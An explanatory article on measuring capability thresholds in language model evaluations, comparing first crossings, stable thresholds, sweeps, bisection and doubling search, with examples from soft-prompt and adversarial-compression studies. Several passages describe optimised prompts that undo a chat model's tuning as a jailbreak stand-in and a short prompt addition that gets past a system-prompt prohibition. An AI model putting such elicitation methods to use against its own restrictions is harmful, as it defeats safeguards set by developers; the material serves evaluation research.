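# Threshold searches and sweeps in AI capability evaluations

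## Thresholds, searches and sweeps in capability evaluations

Evaluators who test language models sometimes need to find a threshold, the smallest amount of something that is enough to produce a given result. For example, they may want to find the shortest prompt that gets a model to write a working exploit for a software flaw, or the smallest model that can write one when given the best prompt anyone can find. They find the threshold by repeating the same test with different prompt lengths or model sizes. Each run takes computing time, so a method that needs few runs is attractive. Whether it gives the right answer depends on whether a longer prompt or a larger model ever makes the result worse, which evaluators usually do not know beforehand.

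### Capabilities and how evaluators bring them out

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it tried. The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Tests record only performance, so a failure may mean that the model lacks the competence or that the evaluator asked in a way that did not bring it out.

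Capability elicitation means using prompts, tools or light training to get a model's best possible performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. An evaluator can also place the model inside an agent scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated rounds of acting and revising. AISI warns that weak elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get from the same model.

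Light training is a borderline case under this definition. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that further training can surface an ability the model already had or teach it something new, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. An evaluator who wants to know what an existing model can do has to elicit its abilities without teaching it new ones. Varying the prompt is attractive partly because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

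A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation covers a model breaking out of its local environment and earning money to buy computing power. The paper separates whether a model *can* do harm from whether it is inclined to, and dangerous-capability evaluations address only the first. The results affect what companies release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

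### Prompts, soft prompts and model families

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A prompt is the text the model receives before it starts generating text, and its length is the number of tokens it contains.

A soft prompt consists of numerical vectors instead of words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a chosen number of these vectors in front of the input and tuned them by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce error, while keeping the model's own parameters fixed. Each vector takes the place of one token, so a soft prompt also has a length in tokens. A vector can carry more guidance than a word because its values need not match any word in the vocabulary.

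The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often release a family of models that share a design and differ mainly in size, so an evaluator can vary size while holding most other things steady. Models from different developers also differ in training data and much else, so a gap between their scores is weak evidence of the effect of size. Lester and colleagues used the T5 family, which comes in five sizes, the largest with 11 billion parameters. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) mostly uses the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

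A setting is one value of the quantity that the evaluator varies, such as a prompt length of 16 tokens or a model size of 8 billion parameters. The quantity can also be the number of parameters that training changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* concerns how small this number can be for a model to reach a given performance.

### One response curve with eight settings

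Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find the flaw in a short computer program. She tunes eight soft prompts, each a different length, and tests each one on the same 100 programs. Her pass mark is 60. The numbers are invented and, for simplicity, contain no chance error.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Flaws found in 100 programs | Result at a pass mark of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | fail |
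| 2 | 12 | fail |
| 4 | 31 | fail |
| 8 | 64 | pass |
| 16 | 71 | pass |
| 32 | 42 | fail |
| 64 | 78 | pass |
| 128 | 85 | pass |

A response curve plots performance against the setting, here the middle column against the left one. It is monotone if performance never gets worse as the setting increases. This one rises up to 16 tokens, drops at 32 and recovers at 64, so it is not monotone.

The first crossing is the smallest setting at which performance reaches the pass mark. Here it is 8 tokens. The stable threshold is the smallest setting that passes and above which every larger setting tested also passes. Here it is 64 tokens, because the failure at 32 rules out 32 and everything below it. The lengths 8 and 16 form a success window, which is a run of adjacent passing settings with failing settings on both sides.

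In symbols, let *f*(*s*) be the score at setting *s* and let τ be the pass mark. Over the tested settings,

first crossing = min { *s* : *f*(*s*) ≥ τ }

stable threshold = min { *s* : *f*(*t*) ≥ τ for every tested *t* ≥ *s* }

The stable threshold is a passing setting, so it cannot be below the first crossing. On a monotone curve the two are equal. If *c* is the first crossing, any larger setting *t* has *f*(*t*) ≥ *f*(*c*) ≥ τ, so *c* meets the condition for the stable threshold. No smaller setting can meet it, because all of them fail. In the table, changing the score at 32 tokens from 42 to 74 would make the scores increase throughout, moving the stable threshold from 64 tokens to 8 and leaving the first crossing at 8.

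The two thresholds differ only when performance reaches the pass mark and then falls below it, so they can coincide on a curve that is not monotone. If the score at 32 tokens were 65, the curve would still dip from 71, but it would stay above the pass mark and both thresholds would again be 8. A curve can also have a first crossing but no stable threshold. If the 128-token prompt, the longest tested, had yielded only 50 flaws, it would fail and no setting could satisfy the definition.

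The choice of pass mark therefore matters a good deal. On the scores in the table, a mark of 40 lets the 32-token prompt through and puts both thresholds at 8, while a mark of 75 puts both at 64. Any whole-number mark from 43 to 71 separates them. An evaluator who picked the mark after seeing the curve could pick the finding along with it, which is a good reason to follow the advice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) that evaluators define and agree on capability thresholds at the design stage. (A "capability threshold" in that sense is a level of performance, and corresponds to the pass mark here. The first crossing and the stable threshold are settings.)

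### Why evaluators want the smallest setting

Nordby measures how easily a model can reach a behaviour by conditional distance, the fewest soft-prompt tokens that bring the loss (a measure of error) down to a chosen level. This makes conditional distance a first crossing. Nordby regards a behaviour that needs only one token as trivially accessible to the model, and one that needs many as distant.

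Other things being equal, a user has fewer written prompts to search through when a shorter one will work. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible one-token prompts and 2.5 billion two-token prompts. Findings about soft prompts apply less directly to typed ones, because tuning a soft prompt requires access to the model's parameters, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have, and a short soft prompt does not by itself prove that an equally short typed one exists.

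Another reason to look for the shortest effective prompt is to save resources. Lester and colleagues looked for the shortest soft prompt that still performed well because each extra token adds parameters to tune. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), a mathematical treatment of which outputs a prompt of limited length can produce, adds that shorter prompts need less computation and memory.

Developers can decide when to begin testing for a capability by finding the smallest model in a family that has it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that, before a large training run, developers evaluate weaker models from earlier runs and from experiments leading up to the new one, and try to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. If a capability first appears at 8 billion parameters, a developer planning a 70-billion-parameter model has reason to prepare the relevant tests before training starts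 and to run them at intervals during it.

Company policies also depend on early warning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. Google considers size, among other characteristics, when it judges whether a new version of a model is materially more capable than the last one it assessed.

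The choice between the two thresholds depends on the decision being made. Every tested setting below the first crossing fails, every tested setting from the stable threshold upwards passes, and the results in between are mixed. A developer deciding when to start testing should use the first crossing, since the capability is already present at that size, even if a larger model in the family then fails. Inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models get larger, can produce this pattern. The first crossing also matters to a developer who responds to worrying results by training a smaller model than planned, which Shevlane and colleagues call careful scaling, because a size above the first crossing offers little reassurance, whatever the stable threshold is. The stable threshold is useful for claiming that every tested setting from a certain size upwards passes, for instance that all tested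 prompts of 64 tokens or more pass.

Both numbers depend on how the evaluator elicited the capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about one testing configuration. "8 tokens" means little without the model, the kind of prompt, the tuning effort and the pass mark. More tuning might have brought the 4-token prompt in the table up to 60. The first crossing reported is therefore an upper bound on the shortest prompt that could work, and the failures below it are weak evidence that nothing shorter would. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have in many cases drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

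### Searches and sweeps

A sweep tests a set of settings that the evaluator has fixed in advance or drawn at random. Lester and colleagues swept prompt length over 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 tokens at each of the five T5 sizes. They trained separate soft prompts for each of the 25 combinations, each prompt for 30,000 steps. Nordby used lengths of 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 for most tasks. Since no test in a sweep depends on the result of another, an evaluator with enough computers can run them all at once.

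A search chooses each test from earlier results and stops when it has an answer. On the invented curve, one evaluator might start with the shortest prompt and double the length until something passes. She tests 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens and reports 8. A colleague might start with the longest prompt and halve it until something fails. He tests 128, 64 and 32, and reports 64 because 32 fails. Each skips at least half of the eight tests. She has found the first crossing and he has found the stable threshold, but neither can tell from the results that the other value exists. If the curve were monotone, with 74 in place of 42, both would have reported 8. Bisection keeps one failing and one passing setting and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. When the range is long, it needs far fewer tests than either of these searches, but it leaves more of the curve untested.

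A sweep over all eight lengths would have shown the success window and the failure at 32, but a sweep over fewer lengths might not have. An evaluator who had chosen in advance to test only 1, 4, 32 and 128 tokens would have recorded scores of 5, 31, 42 and 85, a curve that appears monotone, and would have put both thresholds at 128.

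## The minimal effective prompt length

In the invented example, a prompt worked if the model found at least 60 flaws with its help. Researchers who have measured the shortest effective prompt on real models required a loss below a chosen level, the exact reproduction of a sentence, or one particular next token. Others counted trained parameters instead of prompt tokens. The meaning of a result such as "four" therefore depends on the test of success and the unit counted.

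### Conditional distance and conditional saturation

Let *L*(*n*) be the loss that a given model reaches on a given task with a tuned soft prompt of *n* tokens. For a chosen loss level *T*, Nordby's conditional distance is

*C* = min { *n* : *L*(*n*) ≤ *T* }

Lower losses are better, so *T* is a maximum, whereas the pass mark in the example was a minimum. If no length brings the loss down to *T*, then *C* is undefined, which Nordby reads as a sign that the behaviour may be impossible to elicit through the model's inputs.

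Most of his tasks offered no obvious choice of *T*, so he relied mainly on a second measure, conditional saturation. He intends it to mark the length beyond which extra tokens stop making a meaningful difference. The paper prints it as

*S* = min { *n* : *L*(*n* + 1) − *L*(*n*) ≤ ε }

where ε is the smallest improvement that counts as meaningful.

The subtraction runs the wrong way. When an extra token helps, the loss falls and *L*(*n* + 1) − *L*(*n*) is negative, which puts it below any positive ε. The condition therefore holds as soon as a token helps, however much it helps. On Nordby's chess task, one soft-prompt token cut the loss of the 70-million-parameter model from 2.99 to 1.95. The difference is −1.04, so the printed formula puts saturation at 0 tokens, while Nordby himself puts it somewhere around 512. Reversing the sign gives the rule that his text describes:

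*S* = min { *n* : *L*(*n*) − *L*(*n* + 1) ≤ ε }

Even the corrected rule can stop too early, as Nordby's data on TinyLlama show. TinyLlama is a 1.1-billion-parameter model that also comes in a version fine-tuned for chat. Nordby tuned soft prompts to make the chat version go back to predicting ordinary web text, as a stand-in for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its trained restrictions).

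| Soft-prompt tokens | Loss of the chat model | Improvement on the previous length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3342 | |
| 1 | 2.3535 | −0.0193 |
| 4 | 2.3071 | 0.0464 |
| 16 | 2.2958 | 0.0113 |
| 64 | 2.2935 | 0.0023 |

Suppose ε is 0.005, and let the next tested length stand in for *n* + 1. The corrected rule stops at 0 tokens, because adding one token raises the loss by 0.0193 instead of lowering it by more than ε. This result implies that the model needs no prompt, even though 4 tokens lower the loss by 0.0271 compared with no prompt, and 64 tokens lower it by 0.0407. The printed rule does no better, because it passes over 0, where the loss rises by more than ε, and stops at 1 token, the only tested length with a higher loss than no prompt.

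The trouble is that both rules look just one step ahead. A safer rule compares each length with every longer one:

*S*′ = min { *n* : *L*(*n*) − *L*(*m*) ≤ ε for every tested *m* > *n* }

On the TinyLlama losses, this gives 16 tokens, since longer prompts reduce the loss by only another 0.0023. The same change turns a first crossing into a stable threshold, by replacing a condition on one setting with a condition on all larger settings.

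The saturation length also depends on the spacing of the tested lengths. Nordby's formula compares *n* with *n* + 1, but his tested lengths are 3, 12 and 48 tokens apart after the first step. Going from 4 to 16 tokens improved the loss by 0.0113 in total, which is less than 0.001 per token. Applying the same ε of 0.005 to the average improvement per token would therefore give a saturation length of 4 tokens, while comparing consecutive tested lengths gives 16. A report of a saturation length needs to include both ε and the tested lengths.

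Conditional distance avoids these problems but depends heavily on *T*. One natural choice for *T* is 2.3097, the loss of the original TinyLlama, before chat tuning, with no prompt. The chat model gets below that with 4 tokens, so *C* is 4. But soft prompts also lower the original model's loss, to 2.2848 with 64 tokens, probably because the web text differs a little from its training data. If *T* is 2.2848, *C* is undefined, because the chat model doesn't reach that loss at any tested length. Nordby compares the two models at equal prompt lengths, which is fairer. The gap between them shrinks from 0.0245 with no prompt to 0.0087 with 64 tokens, so the soft prompt undid a good part of the chat tuning but not all of it.

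### Easy and distant behaviours in Nordby's experiments

Besides TinyLlama, Nordby's experiments use the three small Pythia models, with soft prompts of up to 64 tokens on most tasks. For chess he used up to 1,024 tokens, which limited him to the two smaller models because everything ran on a single graphics card. He then measured the loss on held-out data.

The tasks differ enormously in how many tokens they need. These are the losses of the 70-million-parameter model on three of them:

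| Soft-prompt tokens | Repeating a one-token string | Repeating a nine-token string | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.11 |
| 256 | | | 1.01 |
| 512 | | | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | | | 0.995 |

Four tokens are enough to make the model repeat a single token almost perfectly. Repeating a nine-token string takes closer to 64. Chess performance still improves between 256 and 512 tokens, and for the 160-million-parameter model it improves up to 1,024. How much of this improvement counts again depends on ε. On the chess column, the corrected rule gives 256 tokens if ε is 0.05 and 512 if it is 0.01.

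Nordby notes that even the best of these models struggled to produce valid chess moves, so the results don't show that they can play chess if they get a long enough prompt. He suspects that the soft prompts were repurposing bits of unrelated machinery to improve surface features such as the format of a move. A falling loss shows that the model predicts the text better, but a dangerous-capability evaluation has to test whether the output works. A soft prompt that lowers the loss on exploit code may show only that the model can imitate the look of exploit code.

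Nordby included a task on which he expected soft prompts to fail, predicting text from Pythia's training data. The models had already practiced this extensively, and no prompt length lowered the loss at any of the three model sizes. This is a useful check on the method because it shows that tuning a soft prompt does not improve performance on every task.

Conditional distance also tends to shrink as models grow. In another task, the models had to predict the token eight places ahead instead of the next one. With *T* at 10.5, the smallest length that passed was 16 tokens for the 70-million-parameter model, 4 for the 160-million one and 1 for the 410-million one. This steady decline depends partly on the choice of *T*, since with *T* at 10 the lengths are 16, 16 and 1. Lester and colleagues had found a trend in the same direction with T5, but three small models and five lengths are too few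 to establish how fast the distance shrinks.

### The adversarial compression ratio

A soft prompt is useful inside a laboratory, but a user types words. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, looked for the shortest prompt made of ordinary tokens that gets a model to produce one particular text exactly. Their interest was in copyright and privacy, where the question is whether a model has stored a passage from its training data. If *y* is the target text and *x*\* is the shortest prompt that produces it, the adversarial compression ratio is

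ACR = |*y*| / |*x*\*|

where the bars mean length in tokens. The model has to produce *y* under greedy decoding, which means always taking the most likely next token. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt is shorter than the text it brings out, and Schwarzschild and colleagues then count the text as memorised. The reasoning is that the missing information must have come from the model. For a 12-token line from *Hamlet* they found a prompt of 4 tokens, a ratio of 3.

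The method for estimating *x*\* combines a prompt optimiser, which keeps altering a prompt to make the target more likely, with a search that shortens the prompt after a success and lengthens it after a failure. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, it compressed almost half of a set of famous quotations, but none of 100 random strings and none of the sentences taken from Associated Press articles published after the model's training.

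The measure can also reveal text that a model appears not to have. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used the system prompt to tell a chat model not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request for one. The optimiser still found a short addition to the request that produced the quotation, with nearly as few tokens as it needed without the prohibition. The researchers also trained a small model on questions about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of the answers. After 16 steps of forgetting, the model could not complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share remained compressible. An evaluator who only asked the questions would have concluded too soon that the information was gone.

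The method's weak point is the claim that a short prompt proves the model has memorised the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on two sentences by athletes, using Llama 2 13B. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line about missing the shots you don't take, the optimiser found a 14-token prompt that produces the line's 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21. The other sentence was a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model cannot have memorised because it dates from 2023. The optimiser found a 22-token prompt for the remark's 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05, so this sentence also passed the test for memorisation.

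Part of the explanation is that nothing prevents the optimiser from putting the answer into the prompt. The prompt for Brunson's remark reuses several of its content words, and Cooper and colleagues note that even the 4-token prompt for the line from *Hamlet* contains the line's opening words. They suggest a penalty for reused tokens but have not tested it. Even a small penalty would bring the ratio for Brunson's remark below 1, as long as it added more than one token to the prompt's length.

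The counterexample shows that a ratio above 1 does not prove memorisation, but a single sentence cannot show how often the procedure goes wrong. Cooper and colleagues also had to relax the test of success, because 11 of the 16 runs that the original code marked as successful did not reproduce the target under greedy decoding. Their substitute accepts a prompt if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the target's tokens is at least 0.9. For a 23-token sentence, that permits an overall probability as low as 0.9²³, or about 9%. The ratio of 1.05 is also only just above 1, and the Associated Press sentences had produced no false alarms, though with a different model.

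To find that out, Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison. The evaluator applies the same procedure to the sentence in question and to *N* similar sentences that the model cannot have seen, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of unseen sentences that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If 4 of 99 unseen sentences score as high as the candidate, *p* is 5/100. If the candidate were unseen text of the same kind, a value that low or lower would come up at most 5% of the time. With Brunson's remark as the only unseen sentence, *p* for the Gretzky line is 1/2 even though its ratio is higher, so the pair can't show whether Llama 2 memorised the Gretzky line. The comparison also removes the need for a fixed cut-off at a ratio of 1, which would become less reliable as optimisers improve, because a better optimiser finds shorter prompts for unseen sentences as well as memorised ones.

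Cooper and colleagues illustrate the principle with an absurd case in which they asked a 32-billion-parameter chat model to repeat passages included in its prompt. The model reproduced 70.1% of the passages from its training data, which would look impressive if it had not also reproduced 70.6% of the passages that were not in its training data.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face a similar problem, because an optimised prompt that gets a model to write a working exploit may have supplied the difficult part. One way to check would be to run the same optimiser on a model that plainly lacks the capability, though a fair match for a model is harder to find than one for a sentence.

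### How many outputs a short prompt can reach

Instead of asking how long a prompt has to be for one target, it is possible to fix the length and ask how many targets are within reach. *What's the Magic Word?* does this with an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with input signals. Let *R*ₖ(*x*) be the set of outputs that a model can produce when some prompt of at most *k* tokens stands in front of the text *x*. For a collection of texts *x*, each paired with a target output *y*, the model is *k*-ε controllable if

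Pr( *y* is not in *R*ₖ(*x*) ) ≤ ε

Here ε is a failure rate, unrelated to Nordby's ε. A model that is 10-0.05 controllable on a collection can reach at least 95% of the targets in it with prompts of 10 tokens or fewer.

The experiments used passages from Wikipedia and targeted a single next token. On 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, the optimisers found a prompt of at most 10 tokens that produced the true next token in 97.16% of cases for Falcon-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters. For another test, on 25 passages, they searched for prompts that would produce each of the 75 next tokens that were already most likely under the model, and succeeded 89.39% of the time. The figure dropped to 46.43% for targets drawn evenly from the whole range of most to least likely next tokens. In the notation above, the smallest ε that the experiments establish for *k* = 10 is about 0.03, 0.11 and 0.54 for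 these three sets of targets, respectively.

So the same model looks almost completely steerable or barely half steerable, depending on which targets are in the collection. Within the last group, a target's initial rank made little difference to the length of the prompt it needed, provided the optimiser found one. Prompts of 4 tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out an output just because the model initially gives it a low probability. However, these figures are for single-token targets, so they don't show that 10 tokens would be enough to steer a model through a long piece of work, where each token it writes affects the next.

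*k*-ε controllability is monotone because its definition allows prompts of at most *k* tokens. Any output reachable under a 4-token limit is also reachable under a 6-token limit, since the 4-token prompt is still allowed. Nordby's *L*(*n*), by contrast, uses exactly *n* tokens and can get worse as *n* grows. An evaluator who wants the same guarantee can record the best result over all lengths up to *n*, but then has to test the shorter lengths too.

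### Counting trained parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning remains when training may alter only *n* of a model's parameters. If *P*(*n*) is the performance after training *n* parameters, *P*(0) the performance before training and *P*(all) the performance after training all of them, the share of the gap recovered is

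( *P*(*n*) − *P*(0) ) / ( *P*(all) − *P*(0) )

Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The paper reports that a logistic curve fits this relationship across several task types and model families. Such a curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, so there is no point at which the capability suddenly appears. The "minimal number of parameters" therefore depends on the share of the gap the evaluator requires, and moving from 50% to 95% can raise it a hundredfold or more. Because a logistic curve always rises, the fit would also smooth over any case where training more parameters recovered less of the gap.

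The training method matters at least as much. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or supervised training, which imitates worked solutions. The model solved 76% of the problems before training. With 13 trained parameters, it reached 91% by reinforcement learning but only 83% by supervised training. With 120, it reached 95% and 84%. An evaluator with a pass mark of 90% would report a minimum of 13 or fewer parameters for reinforcement learning, but would find that supervised training still failed at 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

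The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In another of their set-ups, which took its baseline from earlier work, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 parameters. The final score is almost the same as in the first set-up, but the gain is less than 4 points instead of 15. A better prompt or a different way of marking the answers may therefore have been enough to produce much of the apparent gain from the 13 parameters in the first set-up.

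Changing the optimiser can also change the result, even when the parameters stay the same. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained the same sort of tiny additions, with one to four parameters, by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which values to try next. In most of their comparisons, it performed about as well as reinforcement learning. With two parameters on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, it scored 4.9 points higher on GSM8K when the model sampled its answers at random, and 1.0 point lower under greedy decoding. The best choice of optimiser may therefore depend on how the evaluator has the model produce its answers.

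Parameter counts cannot be converted into prompt lengths. A single soft-prompt token in a 7-billion-parameter model is a vector of several thousand numbers, so 13 parameters are far fewer than one token contains. Parameters also differ in how much of the network they affect. Each of the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained controls a fixed random pattern of changes across many layers, whereas a parameter picked at random from the model is a single weight in one layer.

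Training parameters can teach a model something new, unlike tuning a prompt. Keeping the number of trained parameters very small gives some protection against this, as 13 parameters have little room for new knowledge. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes measuring that information in bits, because a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training. If these results hold up, a low count is evidence that the capability was already there. A high count could mean either that the model had to learn something or that the optimiser was inefficient.

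### Upper bounds on the true minimum

The shortest prompt found for a real model is an upper bound on the minimal length, like the 8 tokens in the invented example, because the optimiser may have missed a shorter one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also describes its parameter counts as upper bounds. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that shorter prompts than theirs may exist, and because prompt length is the denominator of their ratio, the ratios they report are lower bounds. Similarly, the 46.43% reported for Falcon-7b is a lower bound on the share of reachable targets, although *What's the Magic Word?* at one point calls the rest unreachable.

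Little is known about how loose these bounds are. Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced their optimiser with random search and got slightly worse prompts but the same differences between famous quotations, ordinary training text and unseen text. This gives some support to the comparisons but not to the lengths, since two optimisers can miss the same short prompt. Nordby had less computing power than he needed, stopped most of his tuning before the loss had settled, and used the same learning rate for every task and length. His conditional distances could well fall with more effort.

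Better tuning could raise or lower his saturation lengths, because saturation depends on the difference between two losses. If it lowered the TinyLlama loss at 64 tokens from 2.2935 to 2.2885 and left the other losses unchanged, the improvement over 16 tokens would be 0.0073. With ε at 0.005, *S*′ would rise from 16 tokens to 64. A saturation length is therefore not an upper bound, and poor tuning of long prompts can make it misleadingly short.

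The prompt must also work for its length to be an upper bound. In the 11 faulty runs, the prompt whose length was reported failed when Cooper and colleagues tried it, so that length is not an upper bound. Retesting the winning prompt under the conditions that matter for the evaluation takes very little work compared with finding it.

Proving that no shorter prompt exists is much harder. *What's the Magic Word?* gives such a proof for a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Suppose the existing text pushes the layer's output away from the target by an amount *a*, and each prompt token can cancel at most γ of this, where γ is calculated from the layer's weights and the size of the token vectors. Any prompt that reaches the target must then have at least *a*/γ tokens. The theorem does not extend to a complete model, which has dozens of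 such layers with other operations between them.

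## How bisection works and what it assumes

On models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, Schwarzschild and colleagues needed between a few minutes and about ten hours on one graphics card to find the shortest prompt for a single text. Bisection reduces the number of prompt lengths an evaluator has to try.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Number the settings in increasing order. Bisection then works as follows:

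1. Test the lowest and the highest setting. Go on only if the lowest fails and the highest passes. Call them *a* and *b*.
2. If *a* and *b* are neighbours, stop and report *b*.
3. Otherwise test the midpoint *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2, rounding down if necessary.
4. If *m* passes, it becomes the new *b*. If it fails, it becomes the new *a*. Go back to step 2.

Bisection relies on *a* failing and *b* passing at every step, a condition called an invariant. Step 1 establishes the invariant, and step 4 preserves it because a setting replaces *b* only if it passes and *a* only if it fails.

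Each midpoint test halves the distance between *a* and *b*, apart from rounding. With *N* settings, the distance starts at *N* − 1, so the search needs at most log₂(*N* − 1) midpoint tests, rounded up, plus the two tests at the ends. That is at most 10 midpoint tests for 1,000 settings and 20 for a million.

The distance between *a* and *b* shrinks at every step, so they end up as neighbours. By the invariant, *a* still fails and *b* still passes. Bisection therefore always finds an adjacent pair of settings where failure turns to success, whether or not the response curve is monotone.

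*Binary search algorithm*, an encyclopedic review, lists a sorted array as a precondition for the textbook version of the method, which looks up an entry in a list. In an evaluation, the equivalent of a sorted array is a monotone curve, where failure turns to success only once. The pair that bisection finds then gives both the first crossing and the stable threshold. If the curve crosses the pass mark several times, bisection returns one of the upward crossings, and which one depends on where the midpoints fall.

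### An example with lengths from 0 to 64

Suppose a behaviour appears with prompts of 12 to 15 tokens, disappears, and comes back from 40 tokens up to 64, the longest length under consideration. The first crossing is 12 and the stable threshold is 40. Bisection runs like this:

| Test | Length | Result | Failing end | Passing end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fail | 0 | |
| 2 | 64 | pass | 0 | 64 |
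| 3 | 32 | fail | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 48 | pass | 32 | 48 |
| 5 | 40 | pass | 32 | 40 |
| 6 | 36 | fail | 36 | 40 |
| 7 | 38 | fail | 38 | 40 |
| 8 | 39 | fail | 39 | 40 |

The search returns 40 after eight tests, leaving 57 of the 65 lengths untested. It goes wrong at the third test, when length 32 fails and the search discards every shorter length. That step would have been valid if the curve were monotone.

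The eight pass/fail results cannot reveal the mistake. Every failing length that bisection tests lies at or below the final *a*, and every passing length lies at or above the final *b*, so the results of a completed bisection always fit a monotone curve, whatever the real curve looks like. To check the assumption, an evaluator has to run extra tests below *a* or above *b*. Keeping the scores as well as the passes and failures helps a little, since a score that drops from one passing length to a longer one shows that the curve can fall.

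Bisection can miss even a very wide range of passing lengths. If lengths of 1 to 31 tokens all pass, 32 to 63 all fail and 64 passes, bisection tests 32 first, moves up and returns 64, even though 1 token is enough.

In the table above, bisection happened to return the stable threshold, but it can miss that too. If the passing lengths are 4–6, 30–34 and 60–64, the search tests 32, 16, 24, 28, 30 and 29 and returns 30, although the first crossing is 4 and the stable threshold is 60.

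The choice of range also affects the result. In the invented flaw-finding curve, which has eight lengths from 1 to 128 tokens, 8 and 16 pass, 32 fails, and 64 and 128 pass. Bisection by position in that list returns 8 tokens. If the list also included 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and they all passed, the first midpoint would be 32 tokens, which fails, and the search would return 64. Rounding the midpoint up instead of down would return 8 again.

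If only the lengths 12 to 15 pass, the upper end fails and the search never starts. The evaluator then knows that 0 and 64 tokens fail but has no evidence about the lengths between them. Skipping the tests at the ends is worse, because a program that assumes 0 fails and 64 passes would test 32, 48, 56, 60, 62 and 63, find that all six fail, and report 64 without testing it.

### Doubling search

Bisection needs an upper end that passes, and an evaluator may not know how long a prompt must be to pass. Doubling search tests lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one passes, then bisects between the last failure and that first pass. It still needs a maximum length, in case nothing passes.

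On a monotone curve with a threshold above 1, the number of tests depends on the threshold rather than the size of the range. If the threshold is more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ and at most 2ᵏ, the search takes *k* + 1 tests on the way up and *k* − 1 on the way back, or 2*k* in all. A threshold of 4 tokens takes four tests, at 1, 2, 4 and 3. Bisection over 0 to 1,024 tokens would take twelve tests to find the same threshold, several on prompts of hundreds of tokens.

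Doubling search also starts with short prompts, so it is more likely to find an early success window. It cannot skip a window whose end is at least twice its start, because such a window contains a power of two, but it can miss narrower ones. If the behaviour appears at lengths 12–15 and 40–64, the search tests 8 and then 16, misses the first window, and returns 40 after twelve tests. If the behaviour also appeared at 16, the search would return 12 after eight tests.

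### MiniPrompt

Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate the adversarial compression ratio with a length search called MiniPrompt. At each length, MiniPrompt starts from random tokens and runs an optimiser called greedy coordinate gradient. At each step, the optimiser uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position, tries a batch of prompts with one random replacement each, and keeps the one that makes the target text most likely. The limit is 200 steps at first and rises by 20% each time the prompt gets longer.

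The search begins at five tokens. It tries one token fewer after a success and five more after a failure. Algorithm 1 in the paper also records the latest failing length, initially 0, and the latest passing length, initially the maximum the user allows. The search stops when the next length to try is no greater than the latest failing length or no smaller than the latest passing one.

If the shortest prompt that works for a text has 12 tokens, and every longer length also works, MiniPrompt fails at 5 and 10, succeeds at 15, 14, 13 and 12, and fails at 11. The next length would be 16, which is longer than the 12 tokens that already worked, so the search stops and returns the 12-token prompt after seven tests.

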